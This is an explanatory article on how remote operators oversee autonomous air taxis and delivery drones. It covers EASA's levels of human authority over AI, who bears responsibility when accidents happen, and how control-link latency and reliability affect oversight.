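# Human oversight of autonomous air taxis and drones by remote operators

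## Aircraft without a pilot on board and the people who watch them

Urban air mobility means carrying people or goods over cities in small, mostly electric aircraft, many of which take off and land vertically. Air taxis carry a few passengers on short trips between landing sites called vertiports, and delivery drones carry goods. The trade press often calls the larger aircraft eVTOLs, short for "electric vertical take-off and landing".

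Someone must be responsible for each flight. On nearly all passenger aircraft today, that person is a pilot on board, who looks out of the window, talks to air traffic control and can fly the aircraft manually. A remote pilot does this job from the ground for one aircraft and is legally its pilot. A supervisor watches one or more aircraft that fly themselves and steps in when needed. The term "remote operator" covers both remote pilots and supervisors.

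A remote pilot and a supervisor may use much the same screens, but they can give different kinds of commands. Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary in California that is developing a self-flying air taxi, gives its supervisors no stick or rudder pedals. According to Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation*, a supervisor can send the aircraft to a different landing site, redirect it when air traffic control asks, or order an immediate precautionary landing, and the aircraft carries out the order by itself. The supervisor cannot steady the aircraft if it starts to wobble on its way down.

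Both kinds of remote operator work at a control station, the screens, controls and software they use to watch and command aircraft. The control link is the data connection that carries commands to the aircraft and sends its status back. Aviation documents call it the C2 link, for "command and control". If the link fails for longer than a set time, the aircraft enters a state called lost link and follows a plan that its operator loaded in advance.

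Nearly everything a remote operator knows about a flight arrives through the control station. A pilot on board can feel a vibration or smell smoke, but a remote operator learns of either only if a sensor detects it and a screen shows it, or if a passenger calls. Researchers define situation awareness as perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Workload is the mental and physical demand that a task places on a person, and researchers measure it by ratings, behaviour or the body's responses. Each affects the other. An operator busy with one aircraft stops looking at the others, and an operator with nothing to do for an hour may be slow to notice when something needs attention.

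A person is "in the loop" when the system waits for that person before it acts, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene.

### One flight, from dispatch to landing

Boeing and Wisk divided a supervised air-taxi flight into twenty steps in Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023). They envisioned an aircraft like the Gen 6 that Wisk is now testing, which has four passenger seats and no cockpit. The companies plan these flights for 2028 to 2032, after a first period in which air taxis carry pilots.

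The work begins with the fleet manager, who does the job of an airline dispatcher. The manager uses demand forecasts to draw up a plan for each flight, covering its route, timing, expected battery use, landing slots and alternative landing sites. Air traffic control checks that it has room for the flight, and an outside company reserves radio spectrum for the control link. Shortly before departure, the fleet manager updates the plan with the latest weather, and air traffic control approves it.

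The supervisor becomes involved only at this stage. They review the main details, accept legal responsibility for the flight and upload the plan to the aircraft, which runs automated checks on its own systems. Meanwhile, the ground crew load the passengers, check the battery and decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly. A pilot normally makes that last decision, but the supervisor is not there to inspect the aircraft.

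The aircraft cannot taxi, so the ground crew tow it to the take-off pad once the vertiport's manager gives permission. The supervisor asks air traffic control for a clearance that covers the take-off and the whole route. After receiving it, the supervisor sends a signal authorising take-off, and the aircraft lifts off by itself within its time window.

The aircraft cruises between 1,200 and 4,000 feet above the ground at 110 to 120 knots. Typical trips span 30 to 60 nautical miles and take about 15 to 30 minutes. The aircraft follows its route, monitors its battery and keeps clear of other traffic with detect-and-avoid equipment, the sensors, alerts and manoeuvres that replace a pilot's duty to see and avoid other aircraft. If it no longer has enough charge to reach the destination, it diverts to one of the sites in its plan. The supervisor follows traffic, weather and landing slots on a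 shared display, and can ask air traffic control for a change of speed or path. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. They speak to the supervisor, who has to turn their instructions into commands the aircraft can execute.

Boeing and Wisk expect that controllers will rarely need this, because the routes keep the aircraft apart. But one supervisor may be overseeing three aircraft in three different places, so two controllers can call at once. Boeing classifies this as a normal but exceptional situation. It suggests remedies such as a single button that both acknowledges and executes an instruction. All of them still have to pass human-factors studies and operational tests.

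When something fails, the automation on board starts the response and notifies the supervisor, who can override it only while the control link works. If the link is lost, the aircraft continues along its cleared route and broadcasts transponder code 7400 to alert controllers, while the supervisor confirms the loss to them over another channel.

Before landing, the supervisor, the vertiport manager and air traffic control confirm that the slot is still free and that no unexpected traffic is approaching. Controllers may order the aircraft to slow down, hold or divert. If landing clearance does not come, the supervisor chooses between holding, taking a later slot and going to another vertiport. If it does, the supervisor checks the systems a final time and commands the landing. The aircraft descends, detects the touchdown and switches off its motors, and air traffic control closes the flight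 plan. After the final report is received, the supervisor disconnects the control link, and legal responsibility for the aircraft ends at that point.

On an uneventful flight, the supervisor accepts the plan, authorises the take-off, checks in with controllers, commits to the landing, and otherwise only watches. The concept places the human's decisions at the start and end of the flight, when there is usually time to think, and leaves anything fast to the machine. This division is sensible if the automation works, but it also means that the supervisor's hardest moments come rarely and with little warning.

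Boeing and Wisk divide up these tasks using their own version of the loop vocabulary. Flying the planned route is "within the loop", since a human must start and directly supervise it. Emergency behaviour, such as picking a landing site, is "on the loop". Keeping the aircraft stable is "over the loop", their term for automation in which no human can intervene.

Boeing's concept uses the labels inconsistently. In one passage, supervisors can intervene in avoidance manoeuvres but need not. In another, the supervisor is "over-the-loop" during the same manoeuvres, which by the companies' own definition means the supervisor cannot intervene. Anyone judging the design would want to know which version Wisk is building. The concept promises in general that supervisors can override the aircraft throughout the flight, but a supervisor who cannot cancel a mistaken swerve has much less authority than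 that. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranks AI systems by how much authority the human user keeps.

### Why companies want few people per aircraft

A pilot on a small aircraft is paid a salary and takes up a seat. Boeing and Wisk list the weight and cost of flight crews among what remote supervision removes. With four passengers per aircraft, a pilot on board serves at most four people at a time, while a supervisor with three full aircraft serves twelve. The saving is smaller than that ratio because some of the pilot's work moves to other staff. Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* lists a fleet manager, a hospitality manager and a ground crew alongside the supervisor. An airline would need some of these people anyway, but it needs the hospitality manager, who answers passengers' calls from the ground, partly because there is no crew on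 board to help them.

Every air taxi with a pilot on board needs several licensed people to cover a working week, and a large fleet would have to compete with airlines to hire them. Wisk expects to recruit supervisors from a wider pool, including people who cannot meet the medical requirements for airline pilots, and gives the example of a wheelchair user. It has not settled whether supervisors should have the background of a commercial pilot, an air traffic controller or both, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will make the final decision.

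The business case depends heavily on the supervision ratio of remote operators to aircraft. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* reports that, after a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor managed three aircraft, Wisk's Erick Corona called proof that this works "paramount to making commercial air taxi operations scalable and affordable". Wisk needs the ratio to be three, and any company's findings on the subject are best read with such interests in mind. To their credit, Boeing and Wisk acknowledge in a footnote to the concept that the ratio may turn out to be one or two aircraft per supervisor, depending on human-factors studies and regulators.

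Delivery companies face the same financial constraint with thinner margins, since the fee for one parcel has to cover the flight. Their safety problem is easier, because an operator can sacrifice a drone in trouble, provided it comes down away from people. An air taxi has to reach a place where its passengers will survive the landing, and an all-electric aircraft has little energy to spare for hovering or changing its route. The fleet manager must therefore arrange alternative landing sites before take-off, including emergency zones where few people are likely to be, such as golf courses.

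Boeing and Wisk count a medical emergency on board among the contingencies that the aircraft and its supervisor must handle. In their concept, the cabin has a help button that connects passengers to the hospitality staff and also lets them start a contingency or emergency procedure. A frightened passenger could therefore divert an aircraft that has nothing wrong with it, and the supervisor would have to decide remotely whether to allow it.

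### Where things stand in December 2026

Wisk is still testing its autonomous Gen 6 aircraft. The first prototype took off vertically, hovered and flew stabilised manoeuvres on its maiden flight, according to Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026), and a second prototype first flew in May 2026. In late October the company opened a test vertiport at Hollister, California. According to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026), a helicopter with a pilot on board uses the pad first, and Gen 6 aircraft follow with hover tests and then harder manoeuvres, in phases that run to early 2028. Wisk is therefore unlikely to carry paying passengers before then.

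Archer Aviation, another American air-taxi developer, expects to complete its purchase of Wisk from Boeing by the end of the year. In July, a former Wisk manager sued the company, alleging rushed software testing and retaliation for raising safety concerns, as Walsh reported in *Former Wisk Manager Sues Over Alleged eVTOL Software Testing Issues* (2026). If true, the allegations would matter more at Wisk than at most aircraft makers, because a supervisor without a control stick depends on the software to carry out every command.

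Joby Aviation flew a converted Cessna Caravan 3,199 miles across the United States in September. Szondy (2026), in *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*, notes that a pilot was on board but made no control inputs. The flight provides some evidence about the automation but very little about remote supervision, because the person best placed to rescue the aircraft was inside it.

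The Chinese company EHang has gone furthest in carrying passengers without a pilot on board. A company executive said its EH216-S had made over 5,000 such flights in the city of Hefei, according to 闫 (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*. EHang's Hefei joint venture holds an operating certificate, and the aircraft has the other certificates it needs, but as of late August the company could not sell tickets to the general public. EHang's chief executive said a serious accident in June involving a piloted light sport aircraft had made regulators cautious and delayed the Hefei approval, according to 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, a report for China's National Business Daily. Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) describes the same caution across China's low-altitude industry.

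EHang has meanwhile turned to other countries. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* describes the delay in China as indefinite. On 3 December, an EH216-S took part in an emergency-response demonstration in Llíria, Spain, according to 东方财富网's *亿航EH216-S在西班牙利里亚完成应急响应飞行验证* (2026).

Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) puts the aircraft's total at nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, without separating those that carried people. That is many for a new kind of aircraft but too few to prove it safe. Even if none of those flights ended in a serious accident, the usual statistical rule of thumb would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than about three serious accidents per 100,000 flights. Airlines have a fatal accident only once in millions of flights, and Boeing and Wisk aim to meet or exceed the standard of commercial aviation.

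Aircraft without a pilot on board already deliver parcels routinely. Zipline, an American company, began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016 and has since moved into home delivery in the United States. Wing, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, delivers groceries, meals and other small goods to homes. Remote operators at both companies watch self-flying aircraft as part of their daily work, so most everyday experience with this kind of oversight comes from flights with nobody on board.

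## Deciding how much authority the human keeps

Designers have to settle the human's authority before most other decisions, because a supervisor who must approve every diversion needs different screens and a different staffing plan from one who steps in only after an alarm. EASA's concept paper on artificial intelligence (Issue 2, March 2024) offers a detailed vocabulary for this choice. EASA published it ahead of binding rules to show companies what it expects to ask of them. The paper defines authority as the ability to make decisions without approval from the other member of the team, whether human or machine.

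### The EASA levels

EASA builds on a model of automation that the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. They divided work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argued that a machine can take over each stage to a different degree. At EASA's Level 1, software supports the human, who makes every decision. From Level 2 upwards, software can choose an action and carry it out, and EASA uses four terms for what the human can still do.

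In *directed* automation, the human actively monitors the software's tasks, can cross-check every decision and can intervene in every action. In *supervised* automation, the software makes and carries out some decisions fairly independently, but the human still actively monitors it, works from the same information about the situation and can intervene in every action. In *safeguarded* automation, the human oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. In *non-supervised* automation, no human takes part in the operation or can override the software.

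| EASA level | What the software does | Human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Supports gathering and analysing information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Supports the choice of action | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions automatically, with directed decisions | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically, supervised | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, safeguarded | Limited, upon alerting |
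| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, non-supervised | Not applicable |

"Partial" authority is stronger than the term suggests. A human at Level 2B can still stop any action, but the software no longer needs approval to start one.

The boundary between 2A and 2B depends largely on how the human and the software share the work. At 2A, the software helps the human reach their own goal, and the designers fix in advance who does what. At 2B, the two pursue a shared goal and can redistribute tasks during the flight. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the software manages speed, using throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. Either can take on a given task, but they never do the same task at once. Sharing work this way requires two-way communication and what EASA calls shared situation awareness, although EASA concedes that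 software has only a representation of the situation.

EASA is less consistent about who decides at Level 2A. Its table refers to directed decisions, but its examples include an automatic landing system that decides by itself to continue the approach while the pilot watches and can abort. Level 2A therefore allows automatic decisions, provided the human fully monitors them and can override them.

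For remote supervision, the boundary between 2B and 3A matters most. At both forms of Level 2, the human must be able to intervene in every decision or action. At 3A, the human can override the software only where safety requires it. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight upon an alert. The operator does not follow each flight and relies on the alert to learn that one needs attention. If the software fails in a way it cannot detect, the operator gets no alert and so has no reason to use the override. EASA allows the human to return to partial or full authority, depending on events and on the concept of operations, the document that describes how people will use the system. A designer has to specify when that happens and how the operator would know.

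Issue 2 separates 3A from 3B by whether a human is present in the operation, and EASA left the details for later. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* described an older version of the scheme, in which a human could override 3A automation but not 3B. The two tests give different results for a supervisor who watches a manoeuvre but cannot cancel it. Issue 2 rules out 3B because someone is present, while the older test rules out 3A because that person has no override. One of the two conflicting passages in Boeing's concept puts the air-taxi supervisor in this position during avoidance manoeuvres. EASA generally advises assuming the higher level when in doubt, which here would mean 3B.

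### What the 2026 draft adds

Issue 2 named Level 3 but gave no guidance for it. EASA published a draft successor, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the draft covers Level 3 operations in which the human is "either remotely present, or not present". The draft also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. A conference paper by EASA (2026) describes a new Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision.

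*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of an EASA draft, describes two kinds of oversight that EASA proposes for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy the human-oversight requirement of the EU's AI Act. The essay is an outsider's summary, so a company classifying a product should work from EASA's own draft, which may still change.

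Remote oversight fairly describes what many drone operators already do. Delegated oversight, which relies on an independent monitor on board, is harder to accept as human oversight because no human judges the particular flight. There are good reasons to install such a monitor, because it could react in a fraction of a second, would not be affected by boredom and would keep working after the control link failed. However, it can catch only the kinds of trouble its designers prepared it for.

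Guillaume Soudain, who leads EASA's AI programme, gave a partial answer before the draft existed, when he told Aviation Week that every level requires full human oversight during design, so that none "will fully escape human oversight". Design is a form of human control, but a designer working years before a flight cannot notice that a crowd has gathered at an emergency landing site. A monitor of this kind makes most sense as an addition to a human supervisor. If a company uses it to replace the supervisor, the case for safety has to rest on the automation alone.

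### Classifying three designs

Before a company picks a level, EASA asks it to list the people who will use the system, with their responsibilities and expected skills, and the goals and main tasks they share with the system. The company also defines where the system begins and ends and identifies which functions rely on machine learning. Its concept of operations must include what happens when the system performs badly. The company then compares the result with the table.

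EASA says to classify whole tasks, such as descending, rather than the small functions within them. Classifying each small function would put nearly every system at a high level, since no human oversees each small correction to a motor's speed. Keeping the aircraft stable, which Boeing classes as "over the loop", would therefore not by itself put an air taxi at level 3B.

A virtual co-pilot assists a pilot on board an aircraft with a reduced crew. The pilot and the software share the goal of completing the flight, communicate in ordinary language and pass tasks back and forth as conditions change. The pilot can intervene in anything the software does. EASA places this at Level 2B. If the software instead handled a fixed list of tasks and reported back, it would belong at Level 2A.

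Suppose one operator is responsible for a delivery fleet of twenty drones that use machine learning to choose routes and drop-off points. The drones make these decisions alone, and the operator ends a flight or sends a drone home when an alert appears. This closely matches EASA's example of 3A. Level 2B requires a human who can actively monitor the tasks, and one person cannot plausibly do that for twenty drones in the air, even if the software lets them open any drone's page and override any decision. Adding aircraft can therefore move a design up a level without any change to its software. If the company removed the operator and only reviewed the logs afterwards, the fleet would be at 3B.

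The human's authority over a supervised air taxi varies by task. This example assumes that the aircraft operates as Boeing and Wisk propose and that machine learning makes its decisions in flight. The supervisor authorises take-off and the aircraft carries it out, which fits Level 2A. When the battery runs low, the aircraft chooses a new landing site by itself. That could still be Level 2 if the supervisor follows the flight and can reverse the choice at will, but it becomes Level 3A if the supervisor is only expected to respond to alerts. An avoidance manoeuvre that the supervisor cannot cancel falls outside Level 2, unless the company persuades EASA that avoiding traffic is too small a function to classify separately.

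Lost link creates a more general problem, because the supervisor can no longer override anything. EASA calls the ability to intervene a "strong prerequisite" for Level 2. Issue 2 does not work through this case, but on a strict reading, any remotely supervised aircraft whose AI makes new decisions after losing its link belongs at Level 3, however much authority the supervisor normally has. A company could reply that the supervisor approved the lost-link plan before departure. This defence is reasonable if the aircraft simply follows the plan, but much weaker if the aircraft has to choose between landing sites itself.

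### Where the level misleads

An AI level describes the most that a system can do, and it does not change during the flight. EASA contrasts it with ordinary scales of automation, where the level can rise or fall between phases of flight or when equipment fails. If several AI levels apply to one system, the whole system is given the highest one.

If the virtual co-pilot could also land the aircraft after the pilot collapsed, the pilot and software would still work together as a 2B team on nearly every flight. But the highest-capability rule points to Level 3 for the entire system, because no pilot could intervene while the emergency function was operating. That rating is sensible for deciding how much evidence a regulator should demand, since the emergency function has to work without help, but it is a poor guide to the pilot's job. The air taxi has the same problem in reverse, because "3A"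 alone doesn't show that the supervisor has full authority over take-off. A designer needs a separate record of who can decide what in each phase, including after a failure.

The classification also applies only to AI-based systems, which Issue 2 defines as systems containing at least one machine-learning model. Companies must leave out tasks that they assign to other software. Wisk describes its flight software as conventional and deterministic, meaning engineers wrote the rules and the same inputs always produce the same outputs. If that is right, the aircraft may have no AI level. Proposed Issue 03 would probably not change this because, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA still separates symbolic AI, which draws its own inferences, from traditional programs in which people wrote every rule by hand.

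Makers have good reasons to choose conventional software over machine learning. Engineers can trace a hand-written rule back to a requirement, but they can't do this for most of what a neural network has learned. EASA also said in Issue 2 that it would initially refuse machine learning in software and hardware items at the two most demanding assurance levels, which apply to functions whose failure could cause the worst accidents.

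The supervisor watches the same aircraft, gets the same alerts and has the same few commands whether an engineer wrote the diversion rule or a network learned it. Conventional software still has to pass ordinary certification, and its behaviour is easier to predict, which helps the supervisor. But predictable software can still follow a bad rule, and the supervisor then needs just as much authority to stop it. If the maker adds one learned component that uses camera images to choose between emergency landing sites, the aircraft gets an AI level, possibly a high one, while the supervisor's work stays almost the same.

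It is sensible for a company to use EASA's four terms for every self-flying aircraft, even when it doesn't have to. Eding Yi makes the related argument in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that certifying intelligent machines is not enough and that aviation must also define the authority under which they operate. Defining that authority is just as useful for machines that aren't intelligent.

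### When oversight is meaningful

A level defines what the human may do, but not whether they could do it when something goes wrong. EASA wrote in its 2026 conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It called for a workable role, with training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and suggested that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

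These expectations amount to four conditions. Oversight of a flight is meaningful when a person has the authority to intervene, the information to know that they should, enough time for the intervention to work, and the competence and attention to carry it out.

A remote supervisor has authority over an aircraft only if commands reach it, the aircraft obeys them, and the company lets the supervisor give them. A supervisor whose manager complains about every unnecessary diversion will hesitate before ordering the next one, even if the manual permits it.

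EASA defines explainability as giving a human understandable, reliable and relevant information, at the right level of detail and at the right moment. This is a good starting point for deciding what to tell a supervisor. A supervisor needs to know that the aircraft has changed its destination, why, and whether there is anything wrong with the new one, but rarely needs to know how a neural network works.

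The available time runs from when a problem becomes detectable to the last moment a command could still change the outcome. Everything must fit within it, including the link delay, the time the operator takes to notice and think, and the aircraft's response. EASA's request for recovery as well as override implies this limit, because a command cannot recover an aircraft that is already too low.

According to EASA slides, the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. The list does not include attention. A highly qualified supervisor who is talking to a controller about another aircraft when an alert appears could meet all three requirements without overseeing the aircraft that raised the alert.

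The conditions can partly compensate for one another. For example, a supervisor with a poor display but ten minutes to spare can phone the vertiport and ask what is happening there. But if the system has no command for an action, more information will not let the supervisor take it.

Philosophers have approached the same problem through moral responsibility. The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in debates over autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a soldier might press a button without understanding what would follow. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own, and turned it into two requirements for machines, called tracking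 and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, an air taxi with a failing battery might have a golf course on its list of emergency landing zones. The planners chose the course because it is usually almost empty, but today it is hosting a tournament. Software that considers only distance and remaining charge would land there, following the plan but defeating its purpose, which was to keep away from people. A supervisor who knows about the tournament and can redirect the aircraft would make the system responsive to that purpose again. So would a sensor that reliably recognises crowds.

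Tracing requires that, for any outcome, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understood what it could do and recognised that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An operator who is merely present in the control room does not meet this requirement.

The philosophical account is in one way more permissive than the four conditions, because it does not require that anyone be able to intervene during the flight. An aircraft with no override could be under meaningful human control if its behaviour reliably followed the right reasons and a suitable person answered for it. The four conditions test only whether a particular person is really overseeing a particular flight. A company has to meet them if it relies on its supervisor to make the operation safe. If it says its aircraft is safe without any supervisor, it may rely on tracking and tracing instead,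 but it should then stop counting the supervisor as a protection.

### Who takes the blame

Boeing and Wisk want the supervisor to accept legal responsibility for each flight before take-off. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how, under such an arrangement, blame for an accident can fall on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over what happened, while the technology's reputation survives. She compared the human in a highly automated system to the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers.

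One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the focus on pilot error drew attention away from the automation, which had left them little practice in flying manually at altitude and then required them to take over at a terrible moment.

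A road accident is a closer parallel to remote supervision. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed her failure to monitor the road. It also listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was plainly at fault, which makes this a harder case for Elish's argument. But Uber had designed a job of watching a machine that usually worked, and it should have expected the operator's attention to lapse.

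One reply to Elish is that responsibility can rest with the organisation that operates the aircraft rather than with an individual. Airlines already work partly this way. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, a carrier owes compensation for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight, up to a set limit, even if it was not at fault. The FAA proposed in 2025 to make companies rather than individual pilots responsible for many drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The best argument for this approach is that the organisation controls most of what determines whether the four conditions hold, including how many aircraft each person watches, which screens they have, how long their shifts are and how much training they receive.

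The reply works for compensation, but it protects the supervisor less, because a prosecutor can still charge them and an employer can still dismiss them. A company can also shift blame back to supervisors by requiring them to monitor all aircraft at all times, which nobody can do. And if responsibility belongs to the company in general, it may not belong to anyone who understood the system, in which case tracing fails.

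An organisation can avoid that last problem by giving named people the job of overseeing the automation as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes an example from air traffic control. Experienced controllers with technical training continually test the software, compare its errors across sectors and decide when their colleagues should use it. They have weeks to investigate a pattern that a supervisor might see only once, for a few seconds. A similar group at an air-taxi company could be responsible for how the automation generally behaves, while supervisors would be responsible for what they did with the alerts, commands and time they had.

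EASA has not settled who is responsible when authority passes to the machine. At Level 2, it holds that the human user "consistently remains accountable", much as a pilot does today. For Level 3, it said in 2024 that the transfer of authority would need special consideration, and in 2026 it was still suggesting that regulators ask applicants who remains responsible. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe their aircraft as Level 2, which avoids the less settled questions of Level 3 and keeps the supervisor accountable. After an accident, that description becomes evidence against the supervisor, even if they could not in fact have intervened.

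## Planning for delay and loss of the control link

Every command from a supervisor takes time to arrive, and some are lost. Latency, the delay between sending a command or other information and its arrival, is a fraction of a second on a good link. Designers have to decide early which tasks can tolerate that delay and which can tolerate losing the link altogether.

### Where the delay comes from

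Suppose an air taxi's battery starts to overheat in cruise. A sensor registers the temperature, and a computer encodes it as a message. The radio transmits the message to a ground network, which carries it to the control station, where a screen displays it. The supervisor notices the warning, decides what to do and enters a command. The command travels back to the aircraft, which checks it and begins to turn.

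Compressing and decompressing video can take longer than transmitting it. *AirSwarm* (2025) reports a test in which commands took about 26 milliseconds (ms) to reach a small Wi-Fi drone hovering ten metres away. Video took about 175 ms, mainly because of compression and decompression. A camera picture can therefore be older than the position displayed beside it.

Transmission delay depends mostly on the type of link. *Control and Non-Payload Communications Generation 7 Radio Flight Test Report* (Shalkhauser, Ishac and colleagues, 2023) describes NASA's tests of a C-band radio (5,030 to 5,091 MHz) that connects aircraft directly to ground stations. For *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) flew drones over rural areas with a 4G modem and a Starlink satellite terminal. For *Towards Reliable Connectivity*, Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla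 and Mogensen (2025) drove around Copenhagen with equipment for two 5G networks and two satellite networks, Starlink and OneWeb. The table also includes two planning estimates by RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, which Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues (2022) report in *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay*.

| Link | Delay | Direction and setting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct C-band radio | About half of control messages within 50 ms, over 99% within 100 ms | One way, aircraft to ground, laboratory |
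| Ground-based control link, RTCA estimate | 226 ms | One way |
| 4G | 80% under 150 ms | Round trip, rural drone flights |
| 5G | Median 13–22 ms, 99.99% within 323–476 ms | One way, city streets |
| Starlink, low orbit | 95% under 50 ms | Round trip, rural drone flights |
| Starlink, low orbit | Median 36–43 ms, over 500 ms or no connection 12–17% of the time | One way, city streets |
| OneWeb, low orbit | Median 57–89 ms, over 500 ms or no connection 19–21% of the time | One way, city streets |
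| Geostationary satellite, RTCA estimate | 720 ms | One way |

Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550 km and OneWeb's at 1,200 km. A geostationary satellite is almost 36,000 km up, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about a quarter of a second to reach it and return to the ground.

The satellite links performed poorly in Copenhagen because buildings blocked the view of the sky. During one turn at a junction, the car lost OneWeb for more than 20 seconds and Starlink for about a second at a time. An air taxi in cruise has a much clearer view, but one descending to a vertiport between tall buildings may not.

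Mobile connections can get worse with height because an aircraft is within sight of many masts at once. Chintareddy and colleagues found that, at the top of one flight, the modem changed cells 7.1 times a minute, compared with 2.2 near the ground, even though the signal was stronger higher up. Just over half of the changes shortened the delay, but the worst one added 275 ms. The drones in the study flew no higher than 400 feet above the ground, while Boeing and Wisk plan for their aircraft to cruise at 1,200 feet or more.

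At 120 knots, the highest planned cruising speed, an air taxi covers about 62 metres a second. A direct radio link that takes 0.1 seconds each way adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which the aircraft travels 12 metres. RTCA estimates that a geostationary satellite link takes 1.44 seconds for the round trip. A little processing brings the delay to 1.5 seconds, or 93 metres of travel. The operator usually adds more delay than either link. In a study that Hayashi and colleagues cite, pilots took an average of 3.3 seconds to begin answering a controller's turn instruction, or about 200 metres at this speed.

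The 93 metres an aircraft travels during a 1.5-second delay make no practical difference to a supervisor choosing between two vertiports ten minutes away. If another aircraft is approaching head-on at the same speed, however, the gap between them shrinks by 185 metres in that time.

### What a link has to guarantee

A control link with a short average delay can still fail when the operator needs it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, is developing a standard called required link performance. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the standard covers availability, continuity and integrity as well as time limits.

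Transaction time is the longest an exchange may take before it counts as failed. A lecture by the IEEE Vehicular Technology Society (2023), which draws on RTCA's standards, defines availability, continuity and integrity as probabilities. Availability, *A*, is the probability that the link is not in an outage. Continuity, *C*, is the probability that an exchange is completed, given that the link is available. Integrity is the probability that an exchange is completed without an undetected error.

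The chance that a command gets through in time is therefore *A* × *C*. If both are 99.9%, about two commands in a thousand fail. Integrity is a separate requirement because an order to land at pad 2 could be corrupted into an order to land at pad 3, arrive on time, and still meet the other requirements.

RTCA's DO-377 series sets requirements for the whole control link system, and its DO-362 series covers the C-band radio. RTCA sells these documents, so few of the required values are public. DO-377B does not specify how rigorously companies must develop the link's equipment and software, so each company has to justify its own choice. According to GlobalSpec, which lists the standard, the right level depends on factors such as the aircraft's automation, the number of backup links and the population below. RTCA (2026) plans to publish guidance in June 2027 on how link providers can derive their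 service requirements from DO-377B, and a revised C-band radio standard in March 2028.

Some of the engineering data behind the standards is public. Shalkhauser and colleagues calculated how much spare signal strength the C-band radio needs for 99.9% availability. With the aircraft 15 nautical miles away and low on the horizon, the radio needed 5.5 decibels over flat land, about 3.5 times the minimum power. Over open water, where reflections interfere with the signal, it needed 19.4 decibels, nearly 90 times the minimum. A link that works well inland may therefore be inadequate for an air taxi crossing a bay.

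Combining several links makes a control connection much more reliable. The FAA's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in challenging terrain* reports that in test flights by the radio maker uAvionix, C-band was available 90.19% of the time, 4G 97.37% and satellite 98.51%. Equipment that kept choosing the best link achieved 99.98%. If the three links had failed independently, that figure would have been about 99.996%, with roughly a fifth of the downtime. Hills that block one link may also block another, and switching between links takes time.

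Over a half-hour flight, 99.98% availability means an average of 0.36 seconds without a link. One six-minute failure in every thousand flights gives the same average but would be far more dangerous than losing the link for a fraction of a second on each flight. A company should therefore report how long its outages last as well as their total duration.

Switching links can also lose messages. NASA switched between two ground stations 599 times in a laboratory. Every switch lost at least four control messages until engineers tuned the timing, after which about half lost none. Reliable Robotics, an American company automating cargo aircraft, combines satellite links with direct radio for busy areas such as airport terminals, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Reliable Robotics Advances Safety-Critical UAS Datalinks* (2026). Such a design has to switch reliably close to the airport,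 where controllers and supervisors talk to each other most.

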